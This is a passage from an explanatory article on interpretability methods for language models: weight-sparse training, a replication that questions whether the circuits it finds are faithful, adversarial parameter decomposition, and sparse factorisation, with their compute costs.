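If the weight from a stream dimension to a neuron is zero, that dimension adds nothing to the neuron's input on any text. Weight sparsity also makes most virtual weights exactly zero. If one neuron writes to four of 2,048 dimensions and another reads from four, both sets chosen at random, they share a dimension only about 0.8% of the time, and otherwise the virtual weight between them is zero.

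A signal can still reach the neuron through other components, and the normalisation before each layer gives every dimension a slight effect on every neuron. The models also contain one dense matrix, which links the current token directly to the scores for the next token. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights would not have to store how often one token follows another.

The experiments do not test the separate claim that larger nonzero weights matter more than smaller ones. The training procedure selects weights by size, but the network adapts after every cut, so the procedure's success doesn't show that size measured importance, as is also true of retraining after pruning. Gao and colleagues found that ranking by gradient attribution gave much larger circuits than their own search, but they describe no ranking by weight size.

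There are also specific reasons to doubt the claim. Each matrix keeps the same share of its weights, so a weight removed from one matrix may be larger than a weight kept in another. The procedure also guarantees each neuron at least four nonzero weights to stop neurons from dying. The researchers suspect that this rule keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, so a nonzero weight may not mean that a neuron matters. Sparse training also does not put activations on a common scale, so a smaller weight on a more variable input can have the larger effect. Even in the AlexNet that Hamblin and colleagues retrained to shrink unneeded kernels, selecting by gradient scores gave better circuits than selecting by weight size.

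A direct test would rank each neuron's few remaining inputs by weight magnitude and by ablation effect. It would need many neurons, because two unrelated rankings of four inputs have the same top input a quarter of the time.

### Circuits that the model may not use

In February 2026, a researcher replicated the main results on simple English stories but found reasons to doubt that the circuits are faithful, meaning that they work the way the full model does. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks when measured in nodes, which avoids the counting problem described above. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

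Four further tests concern the search for circuits:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher asked for a circuit that predicts "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, which the model has no reason to do. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- **A missing step.** In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit has no nodes for queries or keys, so its head attends equally to every word. It still works because the value nodes it keeps are active almost only on names.
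- **Changed roles.** One node was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the circuit. Another detected questions in the circuit but did not distinguish them in the full model.
- **New sentences.** The model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders. The full model was right on 89% of such sentences and on 81% of sentences where the genders matched. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits gave the right word a probability near zero when the genders matched.

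One would expect the last result from a circuit that picks the opposite of the second person's gender. This rule works on every sentence used in the search but fails on every sentence where the genders match, so the full model can't be relying on it.

These tests used zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. In the replication, zero ablation gave much smaller circuits in all but one comparison, so the researcher used it from then on. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but it needed about 100 nodes even to choose between "he" and "she". The objections are therefore weaker against the original circuits than against those in the replication.

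Normalisation may explain part of the difference. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the residual stream towards the right answer, and the other nodes together add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. Scaling the stream to length 1 leaves a signal of about 0.1. If zero ablation removes the other nodes, the signal after scaling is 1. Mean ablation keeps the average output of the other nodes, so the stream usually shrinks less. When the researcher fixed the normalisation at its values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

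Mean ablation has weaknesses too. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits had much more difficulty passing resample ablation, a stricter test. They also ablated the circuit's nodes and showed that the model needs them, but those nodes could have a different role in the full model than in the circuit.

The evidence is stronger for the circuit that counts nesting depth, because that circuit correctly predicted errors in the full, unpruned model. In this circuit, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give 0.01. The model should therefore treat a nested list as flat if the list is long enough, and it did. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list also made it close a flat list as if it were nested. Dense models of similar capability made the long-list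 mistake as well.

### Splitting trained weights into pieces

The replication's problems come from a search that can choose which nodes to remove together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a method that guards against this, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition. It takes an ordinary trained model and writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices,

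$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta .$$

Each piece $u_cv_c^{\top}$, called a subcomponent, reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exactly equal to the matrix.

A separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The ablation test then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ of at least $g_c$,

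$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}+m_\Delta\Delta,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1,\quad 0\le m_\Delta\le 1,$$

and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with $g_c=1$ stays whole. One with $g_c=0$ could be present, absent or anything in between, and the predictions should survive every combination. There are too many combinations to test, so the method samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones. Other parts of the training objective favour subcomponents that are necessary on few tokens.

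Requiring every combination to work is much stricter than requiring only that all the unnecessary parts can be removed at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to a unit's input. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removes both would mark them as unnecessary. The adversarial search would remove just one, which changes the input by 3, so the method has to mark both as necessary. In the earlier example of two inhibitors, which single ablation misses, the search would remove both and turn the unit on, so the method has to mark at least one as necessary.

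Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were necessary at any one token.

This account of the model is only approximate. The original model's loss is 2.71 nats, and it rises to 2.72 with all the subcomponents but without the remainders. With only the subcomponents marked as necessary at each token, the loss is 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Stronger searches for damaging ablations break the decomposition. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers want the decomposition to be more robust than this, but not completely robust, because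 an unlimited search could exploit random interference in parts of the network that an input does not use.

### Six subcomponents or 150

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also compares circuits found with and without the adversarial test. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". The researchers kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction. The search returned six subcomponents when it tested only removing all the others, and 150 when it also used random and adversarial ablations. The table gives the probability of "her" under three treatments of the subcomponents outside each circuit.

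| Circuit | Others removed | Others partly removed at random | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents have a plausible interpretation. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and another predicts a pronoun after "lost". The subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But the circuit is more confident than the full model because it leaves out the computations that favour other words. The researchers conclude that six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer but fall far short of fully explaining how the model reaches it. They expect the same problem in any study that finds circuits by removing nodes without an adversarial test. The replication's nonsense task is consistent with that view.

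The larger circuit isn't complete either, since adversarial ablation still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. It is also much harder to understand, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

The method does not use a subcomponent's size to decide whether it is necessary, so size and necessity can be compared. In the second attention layer, the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent were also the most often necessary, on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The researchers say this may be a coincidence. These two subcomponents make the model attend to the preceding words, which it does almost everywhere.

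A subcomponent can respond strongly to the input and still be unimportant. Another query subcomponent responds strongly to most forms of "to be", but it is usually necessary only after words such as "it" and "there". A query affects attention only if there is a matching key earlier in the text. After "she", there is no such key, so the strong response has little effect.

### Sparse factors

Sparse weights and decomposition can also be combined. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each matrix of a trained model by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The factors minimise the error on real activations $h$,

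$$\mathbb{E}\,\|hW-hAB\|^2=\mathrm{tr}\big[(W-AB)^{\top}G\,(W-AB)\big],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[h^{\top}h].$$

The matrix $G$ makes errors count more in directions where activations are large. If the input channels were uncorrelated and had zero mean, setting a weight $w_i$ to zero would add $w_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$ to the error, which is the square of Wanda's score up to a constant factor. Yan and colleagues also tried a data-free version that replaces $G$ with the identity matrix and so measures errors by weight size alone. They note that this version can place its few nonzero entries in directions the model rarely uses.

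To build a circuit, they rank the units by gradient attribution and mean-ablate the rest. When they replaced one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits typically needed fewer edges to reach the same performance than circuits from transcoders or from the decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues. The original adversarial method's replacement matrices did not reproduce the model closely enough for this comparison, so they changed its objective to match the matrix's outputs. Their circuits have not undergone an adversarial test like the one that broke the six-subcomponent circuit, so having fewer edges does not show that they are more faithful.

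### What each approach costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of the same capability. One reason is that scattered nonzero weights can't use the chip hardware that speeds up dense matrix multiplication. An H100, a common AI chip, does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense matrix multiplication and about 60 trillion on other work. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not kept the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier.

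They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They describe this work as preliminary.

Decomposition leaves the original model's capability intact, but it requires a separate training run that repeatedly passes through the model to search for damaging ablations, and the resulting description is less accurate than the model. Bushnaq and colleagues have applied it to a full language model, though one with only 67 million parameters. Yan and colleagues avoid most of the training by fitting their factors to less than 1% of the data that the other methods use. However, when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices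 of GPT-2 small at once, they had to retrain the nonzero values because the errors accumulated.
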